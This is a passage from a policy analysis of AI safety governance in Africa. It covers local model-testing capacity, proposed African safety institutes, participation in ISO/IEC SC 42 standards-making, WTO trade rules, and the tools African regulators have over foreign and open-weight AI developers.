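Other tests have to start locally. Someone in Nairobi is more likely than someone in London to know how mobile money fraud works, which rumours have led to violence, or what a nurse does when the model and the clinic's guidelines disagree. Local testing is also necessary when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, as many African start-ups do. Fine-tuning can change how the model behaves, even if Ireri and colleagues are right that it creates no new type of misalignment, so results from a foreign test of the original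 version are of little use for judging the altered one.

### Who could run the local tests?

Few African countries had done much about AI safety when researchers last counted. Segun and colleagues report that 26.8% of states, or 11 of 41, had some safety activity. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by groups outside government. Only Kenya had all three, and Africa had the lowest average score of any region on AI safety. The index collected its data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the Continental Strategy and several national ones, so the number has probably risen. The index also set a low bar, since Kenya's evidence included a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy.

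Kenya also comes closest to having the institution that local testing requires. Adan and colleagues report that its AI Safety Institute, the only African member of the network behind the joint tests, has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. But they found no public record of it having its own computing power or running a model in any of the exercises. Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud tasks on its own platform. Poverty is not a complete explanation, since Kenya may have agreed to this division of work and the records show no model runs by Canada either.

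The same paper examines twelve projects between 2022 and 2025 that evaluated AI in African languages or settings. The researchers asked who designed each project and who controlled its computing power, data, money and access to models. African teams fully controlled both the design and the resources in only two projects, a speech recognition study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and a South African university project on the sentiment of social media posts. These classifications rely on public documents and the judgment of three researchers. They still show that African teams can run language tests from start to finish, though neither project tested for dangerous capabilities.

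These projects also suggest that computing power is a smaller obstacle for some tests than people often assume. Sunbird used about 20 hours of computing on high-end processors. In another of the twelve projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who did all the analysis on one ordinary graphics card. A lack of specialists and of authority to lead such a study held the hospitals back more than a lack of hardware.

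Renting a closed model need not cost much either. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, could cost $6,000 a month. At the price they quote, at least $10 per million tokens, the bill would start at $500. For a team that wants to run an open-weight model itself, they estimate that suitable second-hand equipment costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more for a large model, compared with $4,500 to $9,000 for a mid-sized one.

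Access to models is a harder problem. None of the twelve projects had a documented chance to test a proprietary model before release or to examine its internal workings. Several relied on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing, and the companies could decline to renew them. Open-weight models avoid much of this difficulty because an African team that has downloaded one no longer depends on the developer for access. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the closed ones.

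Several writers think Africa needs a shared institution for this work. Segun and colleagues want a continental institute. Wiaterek and colleagues favour a regional task force under the Africa AI Council, which they expect to be cheaper and faster than waiting for each country to build its own. Timcke also proposes an institution in *Towards Tech Self-Determination*, but worries that one with a purely technical role would lend legitimacy to technology companies.

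| | Segun and colleagues | Wiaterek and colleagues | Timcke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | African AI Safety Institute | Temporary working group, then a permanent regional task force | African AI Safety Institute |
| Mandate | Test models built in Africa, study large-scale risks, develop policy | Check that models in use meet safety standards, help countries build their own units | Study AI's effects on power, work and culture as well as technical safety |
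| Staff | Would work with a network of scholars, practitioners and policy experts | Existing African safety experts at first; recruitment of top talent still to be settled | No staffing plan |
| Computing power | Should secure advanced computing to evaluate frontier models | Countries would pool resources | Treats scarce resources as a major constraint |
| Access to models | No agreement with developers proposed | Would seek risk information through international bodies | Accepts that African bodies struggle to investigate frontier models before release |

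None of the three gives a budget or a number of staff. Timcke is the most candid about what an African institute could not do, and sees the shortage of resources as a reason to concentrate on local knowledge. This division of work is sensible as long as someone else tests for the most dangerous capabilities and shares the results. Segun and colleagues are more ambitious and want the institute to evaluate frontier models itself. They note that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so the institute would probably have to rent computing power abroad or rely on donations.

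Finding people may be as difficult as finding machines. Cecil Abungu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, is an author of both the institute and task force proposals and a lead author of the paper on Africa-centric evaluations. Two of the four Kenyan contributors to the joint language test, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon, also worked on that paper. These publications overlap in authorship, so they are not independent endorsements of the same idea. The overlap also suggests that a new institute would have a small group to recruit from.

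South Africa's withdrawn AI policy would have created a national safety institute, but the country does have a new research centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. It opened at the University of Cape Town in late September 2025, according to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025). The university's partner is the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub's website describes its work as research, policy development and training, with particular attention to harms such as fake images of women and girls. The hub is also meant to test ways of reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025).

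Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the hub, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). Foreign money need not bias the research, but the hub's future depends partly on Canadian and British aid budgets. As a university centre, it can publish what it finds about a model, but it has no power to make developers hand over models or to keep unsafe ones off the market.

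## What say do African countries have where AI standards are written?

African countries can vote on international AI standards, but very few Africans hold drafting posts. In the newer forums on advanced AI, Kenya belongs to an international network of safety institutes, and African governments could take part in the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. None of these bodies can order a developer to change a model, but their documents matter because governments and customers turn them into requirements.

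### How the AI committee makes a standard

Two standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a committee on AI called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. Countries join through their national standards bodies. Participating members must vote on drafts and contribute to the work, while observing members receive the documents and may comment.

| Stage | What happens | What a country needs to affect the text |
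|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must offer experts | An idea and allies |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text under an editor | An expert with time to spare, often for years |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments and new wording | Specialists who can read the draft closely |
| Draft international standard | It passes if two-thirds of participating members voting approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative | A vote |
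| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text and usually sell it | Nothing more, until a revision |

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, took about four years to get through this process. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee of SC 42, records that an advisory group started on the idea in October 2019 and that SC 42 approved the project a year later. The standard was published in December 2023. By the main vote, most of the text had been through several rounds of comments, so a country that only votes has little chance to change it.

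Each country works out its position in a "mirror committee" at home. The standards body INCITS runs the American one, which includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Kenya's technical committee for AI had 14 member organisations in 2024, among them the airports authority, two universities, the national library service, a sugar company and the president's office. Members of Kenyan technical committees are supposed to comment and vote on international drafts as well as national ones, according to the International Trade Administration's *Kenya Country Commercial Guide*. The Kenyan group may know more about how local organisations use AI, but it would have trouble arguing with Nvidia's engineers about how to test a large model.

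### Five votes and one convener

SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members in September 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A public membership list from about that time shows 16 EU members and five African countries among the participants: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Any national standards body may join, and some may have done so since. The list gives only the total number of observers, so it is unclear how many are African.

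If all 39 participating members voted and nobody else did, ten negative votes would stop a draft, so the five African members would need five allies to block one. Five members are also exactly enough to offer the experts that a new project requires, but the African members would still need the support of two-thirds of the committee.

Africans are much less common among the people who run the drafting. In November 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 17 current posts, including the chair, the conveners of the working groups and their secretaries. The only African on the list was Avashlin Moodley of South Africa, who co-convened a joint group with ISO's committee on language and terminology, on that committee's behalf. An African convener is useful there because AI models do worse in African languages than in English. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed nine editors, all from Britain, Germany, France,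 India, Japan and China.

Attendance is harder to trace. None of the venues SC 42 had announced for its meetings up to October 2026 was in Africa, though it gave no venues for 2025. Six consecutive meetings between 2020 and 2022 were held online, so attending them required no airfare. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, met in São Paulo in May 2026 and lists 25 participating members for that meeting, including two from Africa, Nigeria and South Africa.

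Money is one limit on African countries' part in writing standards. In March 2026, Kenya asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) for four more years, until June 2030, to carry out a commitment under the WTO's agreement on customs procedures. One reason listed in the TFA Database's *Article 10.3* is that Kenya needs funding to take part in developing and reviewing standards. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) finds that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to work on AI standards, while large technology companies send staff for long hours. A lecturer in Kampala would probably have to do this work on top of teaching, whereas for a Microsoft expert it is part of a salaried job.

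Countries gain influence over AI standards by having a few people who participate consistently. Even India, a large country with a big software industry, loses volunteers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' notes on its SC 42 volunteers list several who offered to work on a draft and then did not respond further. But India also got a study of guidance for generative AI onto the committee's agenda, with an engineer from ABB India as its editor.

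African countries have held leading roles in other parts of ISO. Nigeria's standards body co-convened the group that wrote a standard on preventing fraud, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. Khaled Sofi of Egypt is ISO's president from 2026 to 2028, after beating an Argentine candidate by 63 votes to 49 (SceneNow's *Egypt Becomes First Arab Nation to Lead ISO Presidency*). Kenya has a seat on the board that sets up ISO's committees and appoints their chairs, according to a Japanese government report (Ohde (2026), *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*). A Kenyan, Caroline Outa, was chairing the committee on certification and testing when ISO's general assembly met in Kigali in October 2025 (The Star's *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO assembly in Kigali* (2025)). So exclusion by ISO doesn't fully explain the shortage of Africans in SC 42. Governments and standards bureaus have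 put their few specialists elsewhere, often for good reasons, since food and electrical standards affect far more of their trade.

China has gained influence in international standards bodies by steadily funding the work. Its leadership posts in ISO and IEC technical committees increased five- to 17-fold over a few decades, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). No African government has a comparable budget for this work.

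Membership can also make a country look better prepared than it is. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries, counts participation in SC 42 as evidence of readiness for the risks of frontier AI. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. Only three of the countries are African (Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa), but the same pattern is plausible across the continent, because joining a committee is easier than testing a model.

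### How ISO/IEC 42001 takes effect in an African country

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should set up and keep improving a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that govern its use of AI. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, and SC 42 has written a separate standard for the auditors.

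A certificate covers the company's procedures and gives very little information about what a particular model can do. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, but a ministry in Lusaka couldn't tell from it whether a Claude model would help someone attack the power grid.

The standard is voluntary until somebody with power over a company asks for it. In an African country this can happen in four ways.

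| Route | Who decides | Effect of using ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| National adoption | The standards bureau | The text becomes a national standard, still voluntary |
| Citation in law | Parliament or a regulator | Companies under that law have to comply |
| Public procurement | A ministry or state company | Suppliers need a certificate to win the contract |
| Private contract | A bank, hospital or foreign customer | A supplier needs a certificate to keep the customer |

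Kenya's National Standards Council adopts a standard by declaring it a Kenya Standard in the official gazette. The Kenya Gazette's *Declaration of Kenya Standards* (2024), for example, includes an ISO method of detecting turkey DNA in food. Rwanda's standards bureau takes its standards through a committee draft, a public review and an approval stage (Rwanda Standards Board's *NSD Work Programme July December 2025* (2025)). Local experts can object during this process, but if the text comes from ISO, the international version is already finished. The bureau can adopt it, change it for national use or decline it.

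The last two routes in the table need no legislation. A European bank, for example, can refuse to sign a contract with a software supplier in Accra until the supplier is certified. Such demands may be harder on African companies than on the foreign developers whose models they use, because a start-up with six employees can't pay auditors as easily as OpenAI can. A government that required ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its tenders to make AI safer could end up buying more from abroad.

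Kenya has also drafted its own AI code of practice. The Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024) advises organisations to test AI systems widely before deployment, use red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and keep records of the results. The draft was open for public review from 8 April to 13 June 2024, according to the bureau's *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024). It had not been finalised or gazetted when the law firm CMS described it in *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, some time after March 2025.

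Kenya wrote the code itself and was free to choose its content, but it mostly restated norms from abroad. The five sources the code acknowledges are three ISO/IEC standards (including 42001), a risk framework from an American government agency, and the EU's AI Act. Its scope statement repeats those of ISO/IEC 42001 and an older ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness almost word for word. Copying may have been sensible for a committee with little time, and red-teaming is good advice in any country.

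### What world trade rules require

Most African states belong to the WTO, whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the compulsory rules that governments can set for products. Governments must base these rules on relevant international standards where they exist, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the standard is presumed acceptable unless a complaining country shows otherwise. This is meant to stop governments from using odd local requirements to keep out foreign goods.

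Trade rules that favor international standards can protect small countries. In 2002 Peru won a dispute over an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, because the EU had disregarded an international food standard. But the same rules disadvantage a country that had little or no say in drafting a standard, because it now has to justify departing from the text.

The agreement still leaves considerable room for local rules. Countries can regulate for legitimate aims, including national security and the protection of human health and safety. A standard may be inappropriate because of a country's climate, geography or technology, and the agreement accepts that developing countries should not have to use standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. Suppose Kenya required AI diagnostic devices to fail safely in a power cut and give warnings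 in Kiswahili. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such test, so Kenya would have a strong case for writing one. It would have to treat local and foreign devices alike, avoid restricting trade more than necessary, and normally give other countries a chance to comment on the draft.

Kenya has already notified the WTO of its draft code of practice. TBT WTO Indonesia, an Indonesian government site, lists the notification as *G/TBT/N/KEN/1604*.

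The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so its effect on frontier models is uncertain. A scanner with an AI model inside is a product, but a chatbot that runs on servers in the United States looks more like a service. Services fall under a different WTO agreement, in which each government's duties depend partly on what it has promised. If Kenya regulated hosted models, it would therefore have a less direct obligation to follow international standards. Trade law gives African governments a reason to check SC 42's standards before they regulate, but it does not prevent them from setting safety rules.

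### The African Organisation for Standardisation and the ITU

The African Organisation for Standardisation is well suited to prepare a joint African position on SC 42's drafts, and it could also agree on an African AI standard for national bureaus to adopt. There is little public sign that it has done either. SC 42 gives 28 outside organisations "liaison" status, which lets them follow its work and contribute without a vote. ISO's list of these organisations includes the European Commission, the European Parliament, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum, but no African body. Applying for liaison status would cost far less than sending delegates from 54 countries.

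African governments are members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, so their ministries can take part in writing its AI standards. Those standards are mostly about networks. Y.3172, for example, defines how to build machine learning into 5G networks, which is useful to a telecoms regulator in Dakar but doesn't address whether a frontier model will help with a cyberattack. There is also little public record of African members making their own AI proposals at the ITU.

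Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues that African influence won't come through any one institution, and is more likely to come from shared procurement standards and collective bargaining with foreign suppliers. This seems right for the near future, because several governments could agree on the same safety clause for their AI contracts within months, while an ISO standard takes years.

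### The network of safety institutes

Kenya has a more direct role in the science of testing advanced models. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

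The network's members agree on testing methods and try them out together, as they did in the joint tests that included Kiswahili. Kenya is the only African country among the ten members, so it can probably influence a testing method more there than it could with one vote among about 40 in SC 42. But the network's methods are not technical standards, so a regulator in Accra cannot cite them as it could an ISO standard.

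*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests connecting safety institutes with the standards committee SC 42. It finds that most of the committee's members lack the institutes' deep expertise in AI, and that the institutes have largely stayed out of its work. The gap is wider in Africa. Rwanda and Uganda had votes in SC 42 on the 2024 membership list but no safety institute, while Kenya had the beginnings of an institute but no vote. If the Kenyan institute shared what it learned with the Rwandan and Ugandan standards bureaus, the bureaus' comments on draft standards for AI testing would carry more weight.

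### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025, UN member states created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Five days later, the Dialogue opened in Geneva for two days of talks among governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Spiniello describes the Dialogue's purpose as broadening a debate in which countries with less AI capacity have had limited influence.

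African governments' own requests in Geneva are poorly documented. The best evidence of African demands is a written submission from the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted experts from universities, companies and civil society, along with an official of Uganda's data protection office. It is not a statement by states. Its main requests were:

- evidence on AI use, safety and testing for each region, gathered by the UN panel
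- red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention
- a fund for computing power in the Global South
- commitments from technology companies as well as governments
- a global system of redress for people harmed by AI
- meetings in places that Africans can afford to reach.

The submission recommends that the Dialogue avoid detailed, prescriptive rules and collect good practices instead, so that African countries can design their own rules. But elsewhere it calls for the UN to mandate minimum standards that are enforceable worldwide. A few firm global limits, with the rest left to each country, could reconcile the two proposals, but the submission doesn't specify which safety tests should be global.

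African states gained a place in the discussion and a scientific panel whose evidence they can use. The Dialogue itself could not have given them binding red lines or a computing fund, because UN members had designed it to end in a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated agreement. The submission's request for regional evidence was more likely to succeed, since gathering evidence is the panel's job.

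Attendance at such meetings is also uneven. Nalwoga, writing for the African policy organisation CIPESA, notes that Africans joined the preparatory working groups for the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi but finds a "stark representation gap" at the summit itself.

### Can the African Union shape rules by coordinating early?

In October 2026, Spiniello made a case for early coordination in response to Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*. Bradford explains that European rules spread because companies want access to the European market, while American and Chinese rules spread because much of the world runs on American platforms and Chinese equipment. Spiniello accepts this explanation and doesn't claim that the African Union (AU) is a fourth empire, but she suggests that African states can still influence rules if they use the AU's texts to agree on priorities before international talks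 reach their final stages.

The idea fits how standards bodies work, because a small group can achieve the most at the proposal and early drafting stages. The AU's common position on cyberspace also shows that the AU can prepare for negotiations.

The AU has mostly been late on AI. It adopted the Continental Strategy seven months after ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, and nearly four years after SC 42 approved work on that standard. Its Common African Position on AI was still unfinished less than three months before the Geneva Dialogue. The preparatory work also covers military uses of AI, which UN members excluded from the Dialogue.

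Joining negotiations early does not guarantee influence either. Kenya took part in negotiations on an AI resolution at the UN Environment Assembly, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's water and energy use, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. Material power, in Bradford's sense, seems to matter most when a country with more to offer or withhold objects to a paragraph.

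AU positions and standards votes also come from different institutions. Foreign and communications ministers agree on the positions, while standards bureaus cast the votes in SC 42. A continental strategy can affect those votes only if somebody passes it on to the engineers who cast them, in Kigali or Cairo for example. Some of the necessary training is under way. In autumn 2026 the AU Commission helped convene a school on internet governance in Accra, where regulators, judges, parliamentarians and others practised negotiating AI policy and looked for gaps in the Continental Strategy. APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* reports a call for the Strategy's revision to cover emerging technologies and their risks.

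So far the record supports Spiniello's argument as a description of what the AU could do, but gives little evidence that the AU has changed a rule on AI safety. A fair test of the argument would need a subject on which few others have written a text and Africans know more than most. Testing models in languages with little training data is one candidate. The African members of SC 42 could propose a project on it, ask Kenya's institute for its results, and seek the other votes they need.

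## Can African regulators make foreign developers comply?

African regulators can control how banks, hospitals and phone companies in their own countries use a foreign model, but they have much less power over the company that built it. No African country is a big enough customer to change how OpenAI or Moonshot trains a model, and shutting out every foreign developer would hurt local users more than the developers. Regulators can still make a foreign company obey narrower orders, especially if it does business in the country.

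### Could an African rule spread the way EU rules do?

Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that EU rules spread without other governments' agreement, which she called the Brussels effect. Companies that already follow the rules in Europe often apply them elsewhere to avoid running several versions of a product. In an interview published as *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford listed five conditions, all of which a government must meet to have this effect, and said she thought only the EU met them all. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, and the AU, treated as a single bloc, both fall well short of meeting them.

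To make foreign developers comply, a government needs a large and fairly uniform consumer market. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 10.1% of Nigerians aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 23.1% of South Africans and 17.8% of people worldwide. That would be about 13 million Nigerians, or 1 to 2% of the world's users. India, another lower-income country, had 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone in February, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026).

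These numbers are rough. Microsoft gives eleven other West African countries exactly the same percentage as Nigeria, so it probably made a single estimate for the region. Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* reports that Kenya scores 97.5% in a broader survey by the research company GWI but 8.7% in Microsoft's data.

Africa has roughly 90 million AI users, estimated by multiplying Microsoft's percentages by each country's working-age population. The same method gives about 100 million for the EU. But the EU's economy is about seven times larger, and a $20 monthly subscription would cost roughly a fifth of Nigeria's output per person over a year. Anthropic found in 2025 that Nigerians used Claude only 20% as much as expected from the country's working-age population. A developer that left Africa would lose many users but little revenue. It might still hesitate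 to leave, because ChatGPT's fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

Bradford's next condition is regulatory capacity, which she ties to income per person rather than the total size of an economy. Nigeria's competition and data protection commissions have pursued long cases against Meta, but neither is known to have tested a frontier model. The AU has no regulator that can fine or license a company.

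The government must also want strict rules. Nigeria's data protection law is strict in places, but the country has no AI safety law in force, and the AU's Continental Strategy is only guidance. An African rule would require something new only if it were stricter than the rules in the EU and California, since a developer that meets the strictest rule has usually met the weaker ones too.

The rule must also target something that cannot move away. Consumers stay in Nigeria wherever the developer keeps its servers. Investment can go elsewhere, so a company that dislikes Nigeria's rules on data centres can build in Morocco or Ireland.

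Finally, varying the product by country must be costly. Training is extremely expensive, so developers have good reason to train one model for everyone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that developers may want models to meet certain EU requirements by default, so that products built on them comply too. But the filters and features around a model are much easier to vary, and a developer can refuse sign-ups from a whole country.

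In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order barred only foreign nationals, but they included people inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff, as Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*. Because the order was based on nationality, it was hard to apply to only some customers. A Nigerian rule about customers in Nigeria would be much easier to confine to Nigeria.

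| Bradford's condition | Nigeria | African Union as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Large, uniform market | About 13 million users with little to spend | About 90 million users under 55 legal systems |
| Regulatory capacity | Experienced commissions, but no frontier model testing | No regulator |
| Strict rules | Strict on data, nothing binding on AI safety | Guidance only |
| Targets that cannot move | Yes for consumers, no for investment | The same |
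| Product costly to vary | Yes for training, no for filters and access | The same |

A government that fails Bradford's test for changing a company's behaviour worldwide can still get the company to comply locally, as long as complying costs less than the market is worth. Meta, for example, has charged Nigerian advertisers value added tax since January 2022, which requires little more than a change to its billing software. Sending a regulator the results of safety tests a developer has already run would be similarly cheap, but running new tests in Hausa and Yoruba before every release would cost much more.

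### Fines

A fine works if the regulator can collect it or the company wants to stay in the country. Nigeria's competition commission had some leverage over Meta because Meta earns advertising revenue from Nigerians. A developer with no office or bank account in Nigeria could ignore the fine. Another developer could sell through a local subsidiary with few assets, and the regulator would then have to argue that the parent company is liable.

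American courts are unlikely to help African regulators collect fines. California's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties, but it covers compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the company and gave it a fair hearing. If a group of Kenyans won damages from OpenAI in a Nairobi court, they could have a better chance of collecting than the Kenyan state would have of collecting a fine. African parliaments could therefore give people a clear right to sue a model's developer.

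### Blocking a service

To block a chatbot, a government needs legal authority and phone companies that will filter the traffic. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, but many Nigerians got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The ECOWAS court ruled in July 2022 that the ban had been unlawful, so a government that wants to block a model should first have a statute and a procedure for doing so.

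Italy provides the best evidence that a national regulator can make a frontier developer comply this way. In March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The company restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. But Italy is a much richer market than African countries, and other EU regulators could have followed its example. The changes also concerned privacy and did not require OpenAI to retrain its model.

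A block is less precise when a model has no internet address of its own. Businesses often reach models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where filtering may also cut off unrelated services. Meta's assistant is built into WhatsApp, which few African governments would want to shut down just to block the assistant.

### Public procurement

A ministry that buys an AI service can write safety conditions into the contract, such as access to test results, notice before the model changes, and a right to cancel if the system fails. It can do this without a new act of parliament, but it needs an official who can judge whether the tests are good.

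The developer can decline to bid for a ministry's contract. More often it may sell through a local reseller, which promises whatever the ministry asks but has no control over the model. A careful ministry would require the developer itself to sign the safety clauses. Donated systems are harder to control because there is no payment to withhold. A health ministry that hosts the clinic programme of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI could still keep a tool out of its clinics until it passed a local test.

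### Sector licences and duties on deployers

Banks, hospitals and phone companies need licences, so their regulators have considerable power over them. Nigeria's central bank used this power in February 2021, when it told banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrency. It did not need to find or fine the foreign exchanges. However, much of the trade moved to direct deals between individuals, which the banks could not easily see.

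A central bank could use the same power to make lenders test a model before using it to assess loan applications. It could also tell banks to refuse card payments to a developer that ignored a lawful order, though this would affect only paying customers and not people on the free version.

A licence condition affects the developer only if the bank can pass it on, and the bank may lack the leverage to do so. A bank asking for early access to a model, for example, cannot easily insist on its own audit terms. In April 2026, as banks worried about cyberattacks, Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, applied for early access to Anthropic's Mythos. *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* (McLeod, 2026) reported that Capitec had cleared a first hurdle with Amazon and was talking to Anthropic.

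General duties on deployers apply the same idea to organisations without a licence, such as a farm advice service or an employer that screens job applicants. The law can require them to test the system on local cases, keep a person in charge of serious decisions and report accidents. These duties fall on the deployer, so they still apply if the developer closes its office. But to enforce them, inspectors must know who is using AI, and staff can paste customers' files into a personal ChatGPT account without telling anyone. Developers may also refuse to give small companies the information they need to comply.

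### Conditions on data centres

A government can attach safety conditions to permits, land or electricity for data centres. It might require operators to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, or to shut down a system if a court orders it. Officials would have physical access to the machines, which they lack when the model runs in Virginia.

The developer can avoid all of this by serving the country from abroad. A government could respond by requiring local hosting, but the Atlantic Council warns that this makes it harder to enter the market and could slow access to useful AI in health, farming and finance. Developers that could afford a local data centre would be the most likely to comply, whether or not their models were the safest.

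### Why open-weight models escape

Most of these measures depend on the developer continuing to supply something. An open-weight developer can publish a model once and have no further contact with the people who use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its weights under the MIT License, which lets people redistribute them. If a company in Accra downloads them, DeepSeek has no Ghanaian customer, contract or payment for a regulator to act on. Blocking the original download site would not help much, because other sites can host copies.

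Ghanaian regulators can still act against a company in Accra that runs an open-weight model on its own server. A bank that does this can lose its licence, just as a bank that uses ChatGPT can. Its regulator could inspect the system more closely, because the bank holds the weights. The bank would also have to do more of the safety work itself, since it can alter the model and no supplier monitors how the model behaves.

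Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It attributes this to the chatbot being free, with no credit card needed, and to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies, including through telecoms services. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and DeepSeek looks less popular in Statcounter's (2026) data, where it accounted for 0.02% of chatbot referrals to websites worldwide in March 2026. But referrals count only clicks on links, and many users never click one.

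Many African DeepSeek users probably use the company's own chatbot, which a government can block, as it can ChatGPT. If a phone company bundles the chatbot with a data plan, the telecoms regulator can set conditions through the phone company's licence. It is still hard to regulate someone who secretly runs a downloaded copy to attack a bank or a power grid, because no rule on deployers will make the attacker test the model first.

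### How dependence weakens the threat to exclude

A country's threat to shut out a foreign developer is believable only if the country can manage without that developer. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centres, according to African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty*, and about 3% of the world's electricity generation, according to ISS Africa. Foreign companies supply most of Africa's cloud services. If an African government barred every foreign frontier model, local companies could not quickly train a replacement. They could run open-weight models, but large ones need hardware that is scarce on the continent.

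Money for building alternatives also comes largely from abroad. In 2024 Africa had one notable AI deal, worth under $100 million, compared with more than $100 billion invested worldwide, according to the OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa*. iAfrica gives a much higher estimate of Africa's share, 2.5%. Larger sums are going into infrastructure. Cassava Technologies, a company with Zimbabwean roots, is investing $720 million with the American chipmaker Nvidia in an "AI factory". AI4D reports that Huawei planned to spend $430 million on African data centres.

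A government has more bargaining power against one developer than against all of them. If Nigeria blocked ChatGPT because OpenAI refused to hand over test results, Nigerians could switch to Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, and OpenAI would lose the market to its rivals. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers makes the threat of a block more credible. The threat works only while at least one good supplier is willing to comply, and it would do little good if the alternative was less safe than the blocked model.

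### American trade pressure

The United States can retaliate against African digital rules through trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. The US Trade Representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers has for years included Nigeria's requirements to host certain data locally. In October 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby, submitted its latest list of digital barriers for that report (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR’s Annual Report*).

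The United States has shown that it will use trade measures against African states. In July it imposed a 12.5% tariff on imports from Nigeria, South Africa and 36 other countries, according to *Nigeria, South Africa Among Nations Hit by Fresh US Tariffs* (2026). The main stated reason was forced labour. Oil, Nigeria's largest export, was exempt.

On 2 November the Trump administration announced that it would drop South Africa and Rwanda from the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), accusing them of breaking the act's rules (allAfrica, *U.S. to Drop South Africa, Rwanda from AGOA Duty-Free Trade Initiative*, 2026). The act has given thousands of African products duty-free access to the American market for 26 years, and Trump had signed a two-year extension only in September (International Bar Association, *International trade*). South Africa complained that Washington was raising "new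 issues" after South Africa had offered extra concessions (AFP, *South Africa says US raising 'new issues' beyond trade talks*).

Hardly any African AI safety rules exist, and there is no good evidence that one provoked any of these measures. The measures matter because AGOA's eligibility conditions include progress towards removing barriers to American trade and investment. An American official could call a testing requirement for frontier models a barrier, and an African trade minister would then have to weigh the requirement against exports of clothing or fruit.

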